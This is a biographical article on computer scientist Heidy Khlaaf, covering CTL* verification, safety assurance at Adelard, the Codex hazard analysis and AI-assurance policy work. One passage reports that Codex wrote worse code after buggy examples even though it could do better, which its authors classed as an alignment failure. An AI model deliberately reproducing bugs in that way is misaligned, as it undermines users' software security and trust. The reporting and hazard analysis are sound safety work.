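# Heidy Khlaaf's career: from formal verification at UCL to chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute

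## Career in outline and the doctoral research on program verification at UCL

Heidy Khlaaf is a computer scientist who works on the safety of software and AI in settings where a failure can hurt people. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research institute. Her doctoral research at University College London (UCL) was on programs that prove facts about other programs. She then audited industrial systems, from drones to nuclear power plants, before turning to machine learning.

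Heidy Khlaaf's staff biography at the AI Now Institute lists her posts without dates. Only her doctorate has firm dates. Her co-supervisor Nir Piterman, a computer scientist at the University of Leicester, lists her in his CV as a UCL student from 2013 to 2017. For her later posts, the best guide is the publication years of her papers, which are collected in the csauthors database. Her title at Adelard comes from a speaker biography at USENIX, the computing systems association.

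| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student, UCL | 2013 to 2017; csauthors dates the thesis 2018 |
| Research consultant at Adelard, a British safety consultancy | Open; papers on assurance from 2019 to 2021 |
| Safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model | Open; papers in 2021 and 2022 |
| Engineering director for AI assurance at Trail of Bits, a security company | Open; paper on the LeftoverLocals vulnerability in 2024 |
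| Chief AI scientist, AI Now Institute | Start open; paper on military uses of AI in 2024 |

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as the system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. The evidence can come from tests, reviews, operating records and proofs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property, instead of testing it on examples. The University of Oxford's course outline *Computer-Aided Formal Verification* describes the usual procedure, in which engineers build a mathematical model of a system and then use software tools to try to prove properties of the model. Even a failed attempt may reveal a subtle bug.

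### What testing leaves open

A program with one integer counter and no upper limit on it has infinitely many states, so no set of tests can visit them all. Testing also cannot settle whether every request is eventually answered, because the program's runs may never end. A request that has gone unanswered for an hour may still be answered in the second hour, and even after a million answers, a later request may never get one.

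Temporal logic is a formal language for claims about how a system behaves over time, and model checking is an algorithmic way to test them. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain in *Turing Lecture* that the algorithm determines whether an abstract model satisfies a temporal formula and, if it doesn't, produces a counterexample, an execution that shows what went wrong. The algorithm can always reach an answer when there are finitely many states, but it can't always do so when there are infinitely many, because the questions then include whether an arbitrary program halts, which is undecidable. A tool for infinite-state programs can aim to find proofs in many cases of practical interest, but it must sometimes stop without an answer.

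Khlaaf's best-known doctoral result is a tool of this kind. Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman presented it in *On Automation of CTL\* Verification for Infinite-State Systems* at the 2015 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). CTL* is a temporal logic that combines two older ones. It can describe both single runs of a program and the choices that branch from each state.

### LTL, CTL and what neither can express

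Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL). Several years later, Allen Emerson and his doctoral adviser, Edmund Clarke, developed computation tree logic (CTL) as an alternative, according to CAV's *In Memoriam* for Emerson.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single program run. F p means that p holds at some point from now on, and G p means that p holds at every point from now on. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p holds at every point from some point on. A program satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do.

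That last rule keeps LTL from expressing possibilities. Gordon gives a short proof in lecture slides from Cambridge, using the property "the system can always reach a state satisfying P". If a system M has this property, removing the steps that lead to P gives a system M′ that lacks it. Every run of M′ is also a run of M, so any LTL formula true of all runs of M is true of all runs of M′. No LTL formula can therefore express the property, because it would have to be true of M and false of M′.

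CTL can express this. Its formulas describe a state and the tree of futures that branch from it, using two added quantifiers over those futures, A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". For example, AG EF p means that from every reachable state some path leads to p. However, each F or G must come directly after its own quantifier.

Now take "along some future an event occurs infinitely often", which is EGF p. LTL has no "some future". One could ask an LTL tool to refute FG ¬p, and a refutation would show that some run has p infinitely often, but the answer could not then serve as a part inside a larger formula. CTL has "some future" but must put a quantifier between the G and the F, and either choice changes the meaning:

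- EG EF p asks for a run along which p always remains reachable. Picture a program that may idle forever, with a standing option to do p once and then stop for good. It satisfies EG EF p, yet on no run does p happen twice.
- EG AF p asks for a run along which p is always unavoidable. Picture a program that starts idle and at each step may either go on idling or do p and return. It fails EG AF p, because it might idle forever, yet one of its runs does p again and again.

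CTL* drops the restriction. Its grammar has two kinds of formula, one true or false of a state and the other true or false of a path:

```
state formulas   φ ::= α | ¬α | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | Aψ | Eψ
path formulas    ψ ::= φ | ψ ∧ ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | Gψ | Fψ | ψ W ψ | ψ U ψ
```

Here α is a basic condition such as x < y. The formula ψ₁ U ψ₂ means that ψ₂ eventually holds and that ψ₁ holds until then. W is the same, except that ψ₂ may never hold. LTL is the fragment with a single A at the front, and CTL is the fragment with one temporal operator per quantifier.

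Cook and colleagues motivate the work with properties such as EFG(¬x ∧ EGF x). This property holds when there is a run on which x eventually stays false forever, and from every point after that, another run branches off on which x is true infinitely often. They consider such properties important for code like the Windows kernel routines that acquire and release resources.

In 2015, existing automatic tools for infinite-state programs each handled only CTL or only LTL. For CTL*, one automatic checker was limited to finite-state programs and other decidable cases, while the STeP system covered infinite-state programs but needed a person to supply intermediate assertions and help search for the proof. The AI Now Institute credits Khlaaf with "the first automated algorithm to verify CTL* specifications for software systems". The paper makes the narrower claim that its tool is the first known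 to fully automate CTL* verification for integer programs with infinitely many states.

### How the method works

A CTL* formula cannot be verified just by splitting it into CTL and LTL pieces and giving each to an existing tool, because the pieces depend on one another. A path formula is true of a path, while the state formula around it requires a set of states. Cook and colleagues' method converts facts about paths into facts about states and back, so that an ordinary CTL checker can do all the proving.

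They illustrate it with a program that has two locations, L1 and L2:

```
start:   go to L1 with x = 1
at L1:   stay at L1, x unchanged,  or  go to L2 with x = 0
at L2:   stay at L2, x unchanged
```

The choice between the two options at L1 is nondeterministic, meaning that nothing in the program determines it. The property to prove is EFG x = 1, which says that on some run x eventually becomes 1 and stays 1. A human reader sees at once that it holds, because the program might never leave L1.

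The procedure splits the formula into sub-formulas and works from the inside out. For each sub-formula, it looks for a precondition, an assertion that describes the states where the sub-formula holds, and then replaces the sub-formula with that assertion. In EFG x = 1, the innermost part with a temporal operator is G x = 1, a path formula.

A CTL checker cannot handle G x = 1 without a quantifier, so the procedure approximates it with AG x = 1. This is safe because if x stays 1 on all paths from a state, it stays 1 on any given path. But the approximation is too strict. The program can always step from L1 to L2 and set x to 0, so AG x = 1 fails at L1. It also fails at L2, which leaves no reachable state where it holds. A proof attempt that stopped here would therefore miss a true property.

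**Adding prophecy variables.** The trouble is that a single state, L1 with x = 1, is the start both of runs that stay and of runs that leave. The procedure pulls these apart. It searches the program for places where one step stays inside a loop and another leaves it, and to each such place it attaches a new integer variable that predicts how many more times the program will go round. In the example one variable n is enough:

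```
at L1, if n ≠ 0:   stay at L1, x unchanged, lower n by 1
at L1, if n = 0:   go to L2 with x = 0, give n any value
at L2:             stay at L2, x unchanged
```

The starting value of n is arbitrary. If it is 3, the program loops three times and exits. If it is negative, repeated subtraction never brings it to 0, so the program stays at L1 forever. The change moves the choice from the steps of the program into the value of a variable, and Cook and colleagues prove that the old and new programs have exactly the same infinite paths when the prophecy variables are ignored.

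**Calling the CTL checker.** This time the checker finds states of the modified program where AG x = 1 holds, namely those at L1 with n < 0. The procedure substitutes that assertion into the formula, which leaves EF (at L1 and n < 0), and runs the checker again on the same modified program. The result is still "at L1 and n < 0", because a run that starts with n ≥ 0 ends up at L2 and never comes back.

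The original program has no n, so the procedure must eliminate n from the result. For a formula that begins with E, it checks whether some value of n makes the assertion true; for one that begins with A, it checks whether all values do. Here the quantifier is E and any negative number works, which leaves "at L1". The program starts at L1, so EFG x = 1 holds.

The last step must exclude wrong predictions, such as a value of n that predicts five rounds of a loop whose own condition allows only three. With such a value, the modified program gets stuck partway, and the stuck run would distort results about "some" and "all" runs. The procedure therefore considers only values of n from which an infinite run exists, which it finds by having the CTL checker solve EG True.

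A positive answer from the tool is a proof, but a negative one means only that the tool found no proof, so to show that a property is false the user has to run the tool on its negation. The tool can fail to prove a true property partly because prophecy variables cannot remove every choice. Suppose an outer loop runs forever and contains an inner loop. Fixing the whole run in advance would require predicting the inner loop's count for every pass of the outer one, which is an infinite sequence of numbers. There are uncountably many such sequences and only countably many integers, so some choices stay open however the variables are set.

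### What the experiments showed

The tool ran on a single 2.8 GHz processor core with a limit of 3,000 seconds per property. The test programs were fragments of the Windows kernel's input and output code and of the PostgreSQL database server, plus eight toy programs. The paper also mentions the Apache web server, but its reported results include no Apache program.

| Program | Lines | Properties | Proved | Not proved | Seconds |
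|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows fragment 1 | 393 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13.2 and 32.0 |
| Windows fragment 2 | 380 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 16.5 and 28.3 |
| Windows fragment 3 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10.4 |
| PostgreSQL 1 | 106 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 to 18.3 |
| PostgreSQL 2 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 1.4 |
| Eight toy programs | 6 to 12 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 to 1.0, one timeout |

The tool proved thirteen of the twenty properties, failed to prove six, and timed out on one. Four of the six are negations of properties that it proved on the same program, so proving them too would have been a contradiction. Cook and colleagues report that failure was also the expected result for the other two, both on toy programs, but there is no proved negation to confirm this. The timeout occurred on a ten-line program, and they attribute it to the incompleteness just described.

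The running times were in the range of the specialised CTL and LTL tools, which is a good result for a more expressive logic. The programs are small, though, and there was no competing tool for a direct comparison. The tool also does not handle recursion, concurrency or the heap, the memory that a program allocates as it runs. Where the original code used the heap, the authors first replaced that code with a simplified integer version that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. A property proved for all runs of the simplified version also holds for the original, but a proof that some run exists may not carry over, because the run that the tool finds might be one of the extra ones. The method also relies on existing procedures for CTL, termination and non-termination, none of which is complete.

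### The journal paper, the thesis and later use

The tool extended T2, an open-source prover. Among other things, T2 looks for ranking functions, which are quantities that shrink with every round of a loop and cannot shrink forever. Finding one shows that the loop ends. Khlaaf also co-wrote a 2016 paper on T2 itself, *T2: Temporal Property Verification*. The CTL* code is public under an open-source licence, in a repository under her name.

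Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman (2017) published the full account in the Journal of the ACM as *Verifying Increasingly Expressive Temporal Logics for Infinite-State Systems*. In it they extended the logic to statements about the past. They treat the past as linear, so each moment has only one history even though it may have many futures. For these statements they use history variables, which record what a run has already done, much as prophecy variables predict what it will do. The title of Khlaaf's thesis, *The Past, Present, and Future(s): Verifying Temporal Software Properties*, matches this treatment of time.

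The papers list their three authors alphabetically, so it is hard to tell from them how much of this work was her own. Byron Cook and Alexandra Silva supervised the thesis together with Piterman. According to her USENIX biography, her doctoral methods were developed "in part with Microsoft Research". The CAV paper gives only UCL and Leicester as affiliations, but Piterman had been a consultant to Microsoft Research in Cambridge since 2011, and some of the test programs came from Windows.

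Other researchers have since used parts of the work. The University of Leicester submitted *Verifying Increasingly Expressive Temporal Logics for Infinite-State Systems* (2017) to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, noting that Padon and colleagues had taken up the prophecy-variable technique in 2018 and that two other projects had tested rival approaches on the same benchmarks. The journal article had only three citations at that point. Researchers were still working on CTL* verification in 2024, when Carelli and Grumberg approached it using Horn clauses, a restricted form of logical implication for which general-purpose solvers exist.

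The AI Now Institute also mentions awards for the CTL* work but does not name them. The same Leicester submission comes closest to confirming them, describing the 2015 paper as "selected as a best paper" at CAV and invited to a special issue of the Journal of the ACM. Leicester was Piterman's employer, so this is not an independent source. The conference's own page, CAV (2015), lists the winners of two prizes, the CAV Award and the best artifact award, and neither went to this paper. The page lists no best-paper prize, but it does state that selected papers would be invited to the Journal of the ACM and one other journal. The paper was probably one of several that the conference selected as its best.

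## Safety assurance at Adelard and the risk assessment of Codex at OpenAI

After her doctorate, Khlaaf moved from proving properties of small programs to judging whether whole systems were safe enough to use, working at Adelard in London. A 2019 interview in GitHub's *Leader spotlight* series described her work there on autonomous systems, nuclear power plants, avionics and medical devices. She also contributed to standards and guidelines. Her biography at the AI Now Institute names neither the clients nor the employer for her safety audits, so her published research from those years is the best guide to how she worked.

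### Safety cases and the limits of testing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Adelard builds its cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts a property of the system, the evidence is factual material such as a test record, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for the steps of such arguments to be deductive and for assessors to look explicitly for counterclaims.

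The claim at the top is usually something like "the system is adequately safe", which is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. The assessor has to break it down. For a system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, the steps might look like this:

- Make the claim precise: "the system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands", where a demand is an occasion on which the plant needs it to act.
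- Attach evidence, such as a record of simulated emergencies.
- Calculate what failure rate that record supports.

Each step also needs a side claim that explains why it is valid. Here, one side claim would be that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. A reviewer who disagrees with the conclusion can then point to the step that fails.

Some of the targets come from standards. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, requires developers to analyse the hazards, work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign it one of four integrity levels. For functions that act only on demand, level 1 corresponds to between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and level 4 to between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The higher the level, the more demanding the design and checking techniques the standard recommends. In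 *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard argued that this approach has a weakness, because little theory links the use of a given technique to the property an assessor cares about, such as a failure rate.

Testing measures the failure rate directly, but it takes a great many tests. Suppose that a system really does fail once in 10,000 demands. The chance that it survives n random, independent demands without a failure is 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times. To have 95% confidence that the system is better than this, a tester needs enough failure-free demands to push that chance down to 5%:

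```
0.9999^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956
```

So the tester needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. At ten minutes per simulated emergency, that takes about seven months of continuous testing. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 demands, and a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many. If the developers change the software, the old results no longer count in full. The calculation also assumes that the test demands have the same mix as real ones and that the tester notices every failure. A safety case has to include arguments for those assumptions, because testing alone cannot establish them.

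### TIGARS and self-driving vehicles

The problem is worse for machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. Adelard studied this problem in autonomous vehicles with City University in London, two Japanese universities and the Japanese company Witz, asking how existing methods of assurance would have to change. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) published the results as a set of technical notes, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS). Khlaaf co-wrote the overview and the note on assurance cases. The note on formal verification and static analysis, which she wrote as first author with her Adelard colleague Philippa Ryan, is the clearest record of her own contribution.

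Formal verification needs a precise statement of what the software should do. Engineers can write one for a braking controller, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "pedestrian" to check a camera system against. Researchers had therefore concentrated on pointwise robustness, which they could define. A classifier is robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input within some distance η of x. The property addresses adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

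Khlaaf and Ryan could not find a claim in a vehicle's safety case that a proof of pointwise robustness would support. Such a proof covers only inputs close to a chosen set, and a vehicle will meet others on the road. The distance η is also a poor measure of what people see, since two images equally far from the original can look almost identical to it or plainly different. An attacker doesn't need invisible changes either, because covering a stop sign works just as well. They object to treating robustness as evidence of a vehicle's safety, but a proof could still show that a small amount of sensor noise doesn't change the answer for a particular image.

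Khlaaf and Ryan were more hopeful about components with a clear specification. The verification tool Reluplex had proved properties of a neural network version of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. That was possible because a conventional version already existed as a large table of sensor readings and advice. They expected that some planning software in vehicles might be verifiable in the same way, but that vision systems might never be.

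They also tried static analysis, which examines code without running it, on the open-source image recognition program YOLO. An early prototype of the project's test vehicle, a golf cart, used YOLO in its speed control. A commercial analysis tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and memory errors that could load wrong but plausible values into the network. It also found that two parts of a demonstration program might use the same camera image at once, which could corrupt it. The researchers had not yet traced which of these faults would affect recognition, so the study shows that conventional tools can find faults in the software around a network, but not how dangerous they are. Such tools barely existed for Python, the language of many machine learning libraries. They suggested rewriting safety-critical software in a language that can be verified.

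Ryan, Gareth Fletcher and Kazuki Imai ran the tests on the golf cart itself. In the second volume of the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) report that the team used both a virtual road in a simulator and a laboratory where the cart drove on rollers. In the laboratory they put up a panel with a printed picture of a car, and YOLO often recognised the whole panel as a "bed". This never happened in the simulator, but the simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving per minute and its timing varied, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. Both problems undermine the statistical calculation above, because its accuracy depends on how closely the tests match reality.

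### How Adelard treated AI in nuclear plants

The 2021 report for ONR applied the same thinking to nuclear sites. Its acknowledgements name no individual, and Khlaaf appears only in the bibliography, so it is evidence of Adelard's approach rather than her own work. It is indirectly linked to her work, because its appendix on safety monitors draws heavily on an earlier Adelard report that she co-wrote.

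Under ONR's principles, safety software needs both evidence that its developers built it well and a thorough check by people outside the production team. Adelard's report for ONR found these principles sound but hard to apply to machine learning. The standards for building such systems were too new for anyone to know what compliance with them proved. A complete outside check was also hard to define for a system with so many possible inputs, particularly as a defect can lie between two test cases that both pass.

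One remedy is to rely less on the AI component by adding a safety monitor, a simpler, conventional system that takes over when the AI nears the edge of a region known to be safe. Engineers must be able to describe that region more easily than the AI itself, and there must be a safe state to move to, such as shutdown for a reactor. A car in fast traffic has no equally obvious safe state.

Another is to combine several sensors. If five sensors are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. But they may not fail independently, since rain can degrade every camera at once. Looking again with the same camera may not help either. In one benchmark cited in the report, the best tracking program missed about 24% of objects in an average frame, and it missed 22% of objects for most of the time they were in view. This suggests that it was largely missing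 the same objects repeatedly.

The report also describes conservative Bayesian inference, which can reduce the number of tests needed. The assessor states a limited prior belief about the failure rate, takes the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits it, and updates that distribution with the test results. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before testing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. The most pessimistic distribution puts 90% of the probability at one failure in 100,000 demands and the other 10% just above one in 10,000. About 8,300 failure-free demands, instead of 30,000, then give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. But this reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, and for machine learning there is little evidence to base such a belief on.

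### Measuring what Codex could do

At OpenAI, Khlaaf worked on the safety of Codex, a large language model trained on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced the model in July 2021. A footnote lists her affiliation as Zipline, a drone delivery company, and adds that she did the work while at OpenAI, so she had left by then. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin et al., 2022), which gives a fuller account of the risk assessment, also describes it as work done "while at OpenAI". Neither paper makes clear whether she was an employee or a contractor.

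A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could lead to harm, with a rating of how severe and likely each is. It normally starts from knowledge of what the system does and how it fails. Nobody had that knowledge about Codex, so the team measured its capabilities first.

Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how hard a request Codex could handle. They rejected the usual measures of code complexity, such as the number of separate paths through a program, because those describe the code produced. Instead, they took the features that make a formal specification complex, including the temporal properties Khlaaf had studied in her doctorate, and looked for the same features in requests written in ordinary English.

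| What the request involves | How Codex did |
|---|---|
| Relations between variables | Encouraging with two or three, poor with four or more |
| Behaviour over time | Fairly good on short requests, such as never dividing by zero; failed on complex and unusual ones |
| Processes running at once | No correct solutions where processes had to be coordinated |
| Random or variable behaviour | Good on small tasks such as random number generation |
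| A design spanning several modules | Struggled; worked best within one function or module |
| Keeping secret inputs from affecting public outputs | Lacked the necessary building blocks |

These are expert judgements without scores, and changing one word of a request could make the answer right or wrong. Chen and colleagues made a measurement that supports these judgements. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and asked Codex for programs that chained several of them. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two should be able to chain ten.

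On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that the same team wrote by hand, Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt. GPT-3, the general language model that preceded it, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for 70.2%. Coding models have since improved so much that, by late 2026, they often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

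### From a list of hazards to a decision

The team looked for hazards in six areas: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law, security, and economic and environmental effects. For each hazard, they recorded what would trigger it and what harm would follow, and rated its severity from 1 to 4 and its likelihood from A to E. The likelihood scale was based on a US military safety standard. The standard severity categories did not cover all the harms a language model can cause, so the team added discrimination, manipulation, radicalisation and errors of judgement with serious consequences.

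The two ratings together determine who may accept the risk:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| 3: major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
| 4: minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

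"Stop" means halting operations and fixing the problem immediately. "Senior decision" means upper management must accept or reject the risk, and "review" means the risk is acceptable once management has looked at it.

One hazard is that when a programmer using Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant built on Codex, enters code that contains a bug, the model completes it with further defects. The resulting software puts its users' security and privacy at risk. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B (critical and probable), which falls in the "stop" category.

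An experiment supported the concern. Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples, which were correct in some runs and contained subtle bugs in others. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that it could write better code and was imitating the errors, so they classed this as a failure of alignment. The buggy examples could also have worsened the model's code just by being unfamiliar, but they thought this unlikely to matter much because the code Codex learned from is full of similar bugs.

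The proposed controls were tools that scan the code for faults, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these in place, the team lowered the rating to 2C, subject to checks by simulated outside attacks and human evaluation. The harm is as severe as before but less likely, and this one change moves the hazard from "stop" to a decision by senior management. Khlaaf and colleagues give no measurement of the reduction, so the most consequential step in the example rests on judgement, and they describe the effect of their controls on the ratings as an open question.

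The team also considered whether Codex might help hostile groups build weapons or aerospace systems. It rated this risk 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. Such an analysis can quickly go out of date, since a more capable model would need a new rating, so the team called for continuous evaluation.

### How far the method spread

The AI Now Institute describes Khlaaf's framework as "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but it offers no evidence and, as her employer, is not a neutral source. Rating hazards by severity and likelihood was standard practice in safety engineering long before Codex, so the claim has to rest on her team's additions of new categories of harm and the use of capability tests as the basis for judging risk.

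The second of these did become common. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, also use tests of what a model can do to decide which safeguards it needs. But the laboratories could have arrived at this independently of her work. The two papers show that OpenAI used the method on Codex in 2021, early in the history of such assessments, but they do not confirm AI Now's claim that the industry adopted it.

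## Machine learning assurance at Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits is a New York security company that tests software, reviews code and looks for ways to attack its clients' systems. It is not known exactly when Khlaaf joined. The Codex paper listed her at Zipline in July 2021, and her first dated work for Trail of Bits is a paper of 7 March 2023. She still worked there a year later, when TechCrunch's *Women in AI* (2024) featured her.

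A week after that paper, the company launched a practice for machine learning and AI assurance, which Khlaaf directed. In its announcement, *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), Trail of Bits promised to combine methods from safety engineering and security. The practice would assess AI systems, give auditors and developers a framework for doing the same, and build benchmarks for future models, particularly in cybersecurity. Slides by Trail of Bits list only Khlaaf, Michael Brown and Kelly Kaoudis as the practice's staff.

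One of its audits covered YOLOv7, a later relative of the image recognition program that Khlaaf had examined at Adelard. The audit found 11 vulnerabilities, according to her author page on the company's blog, *Heidy Khlaaf*. Some could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine or make the model behave differently in different settings.

### Safety, alignment and borrowed terms

Khlaaf set out the thinking behind the practice in a March 2023 paper, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023). She argued that AI developers had taken words from safety and security engineering without the procedures that go with them. Her main example was "safety", which many AI researchers use to mean alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values.

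She argues that, to an engineer, alignment is a kind of requirement, a statement of what people want a system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do to people, property or the environment, even when it works as its makers intended. A self-driving car can meet the requirement of taking its passenger to the right address and still hit a cyclist on the way. The rule that it must keep a certain distance from cyclists comes from studying that hazard. Developers who equate alignment with safety can skip this study and call a system safe because it does what they intended.

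Khlaaf argues that a system with well-meant specifications can still cause harm that nobody foresaw, so someone has to look for hazards however good the intent. This is her answer to the objection that a fully aligned system would be safe because human values include not hurting people. It is a good argument for hazard analysis, but it doesn't make alignment irrelevant to safety. Her own Codex team had listed alignment among the areas where hazards could arise, which is compatible with her argument if misalignment is one source of harm among several.

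She makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its defenders notice and how well they respond. In AI, the term has come to mean trying to get harmful output from a language model, which the developer later adjusts. Khlaaf says this explores what harm the model might do but doesn't measure how well it resists an attacker, and that "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name. She worries that customers will hear a familiar term and assume the rigour that normally comes with it. A year later, the AI Safety Institute (2024), a British government body that had worked with her company, still used "red-teaming" to describe experts probing a model's abilities and trying to break its safeguards.

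Her objection to hardware methods is more technical. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and use measured failure rates. This suits parts that break at random, but software fails systematically, because a design error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and only a design change removes it. Examining parts one by one also misses failures caused by their interactions.

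Khlaaf therefore preferred to analyse hazards at the level of the whole system, as her team had done for Codex. But she thought the Codex work's list of hazard sources was too general to help an assessor identify particular hazards, and that it was unclear how to apply the method to a model with many uses.

### Operational design domains

Her solution, the operational design domain, came from automated driving. It is the set of stated conditions under which a system should work and for which engineers assess its safety. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in snow, so its makers state where and when it may drive itself.

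Khlaaf extended the idea to AI systems in general. The assessor fills in five headings: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as the training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age and race, and assets such as data and money.

The domain makes risk measurable because the likelihood of harm depends on how a system is used. Nobody can say how often a language model gives dangerous advice without knowing who asks, about what, and what they do with the answer. One of Khlaaf's hazard entries concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups. The trigger is its use on a patient who isn't white, and the effect is a greater chance of missing a cancer. She rates this hazard 2B, critical and probable.

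The same steps apply to a language model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The hospital and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Heading | Entry for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Application | Human health: sorting adults who walk into the emergency department; no children, no diagnosis |
| People | Patients who type in their symptoms; a nurse who can overrule the model |
| Vector | The patient's text; the model's training data |
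| Protected characteristics | Language, age, sex, disability |
| Assets | Health records; nurses' time |

The assessor works through combinations of the headings and asks what could go wrong. One hazard, from combining the patient's text with language, is that someone having a heart attack describes it in imperfect English and the model classifies the case as non-urgent. The severity is 1, catastrophic, because the patient could die.

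To estimate the likelihood, the hospital tries the model on the records of 100 past heart attack patients who fall within the domain:

| Patients | Cases | Wrongly told to wait | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 80 | 1 | 1.25% |
| Not fluent | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 4 | 4% |

With 120 such patients a year, the hospital should expect about five dangerous errors before the nurse checks the results. It could narrow the domain by sending patients who aren't fluent straight to a nurse. The model would then handle 96 of the 120 and make about one such error a year. The new rule becomes a safety requirement, and the assessor rates the hazard again. If one potentially fatal error a year is still too many, the hospital must add another safeguard or give up the plan. Khlaaf's procedure repeats this cycle until no unacceptable risk is left.

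Much work remains once the domain is fixed. With only twenty cases in the example, three errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Khlaaf does not cover how to estimate likelihoods in her paper and calls it an open problem for AI. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that operating domains rest on human understanding of how conditions vary. A language model might react to something that no clinician would think to list, such as the order in which a patient mentions symptoms.

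### Models without a fixed domain

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed domain. The company that trains it cannot list everything people will do with it, and its customers keep finding new uses.

Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Assessors shouldn't have to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks before they can judge it for one, such as hospital triage.

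This works well for an organisation that chooses a use and can be held to it, but less well for misuse, because a criminal seeking help with a cyberattack will not keep to the stated domain. Someone still has to find out what a malicious user could do with the model, and Khlaaf's team took on such work for the British government.

### Advice to US agencies

In mid-2023 Khlaaf turned these ideas into policy advice. *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* is addressed to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked how to hold AI developers to account. Khlaaf is its only named author.

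The agency had described an audit as a check of performance against accepted benchmarks. Khlaaf objected that a benchmark may be unrelated to what a developer claims about its product. She argued that an auditor should be independent of the developer and should test a specific claim, using benchmarks as evidence where relevant.

She also argued that legislatures and regulators should help to set risk thresholds, levels of risk fixed in advance above which a system may not be used. Without such thresholds, she argued, the public implicitly accepts whatever level suits the companies that build and sell AI. She later applied this argument to defence. She proposed judging the claim that regulation would hold back innovation by a test from safety engineering, which requires those who object to a safeguard to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. She wrote that nobody had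 produced such evidence for AI.

She did not always recommend stricter rules. She thought full safety cases were too demanding for low-stakes uses, and wanted most regulation to follow the practice of each sector, with new rules for new kinds of harm. She opposed a general licence for AI because AI systems contain no unique software components, so a licensing scheme would also cover much ordinary software. This argument is in some tension with her March paper, where she argued that many methods for checking software do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A regulator could agree that a general licence would cover too much software and still conclude that learned behaviour needs special treatment.

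Brown and Khlaaf repeated much of the case for sector rules in *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, their advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They added that claims about AI must be precise enough for evidence to prove them wrong. Khlaaf has kept to that standard, telling Bloomberg in September 2026 that "you need to be able to prove or disprove them", a remark collected in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*.

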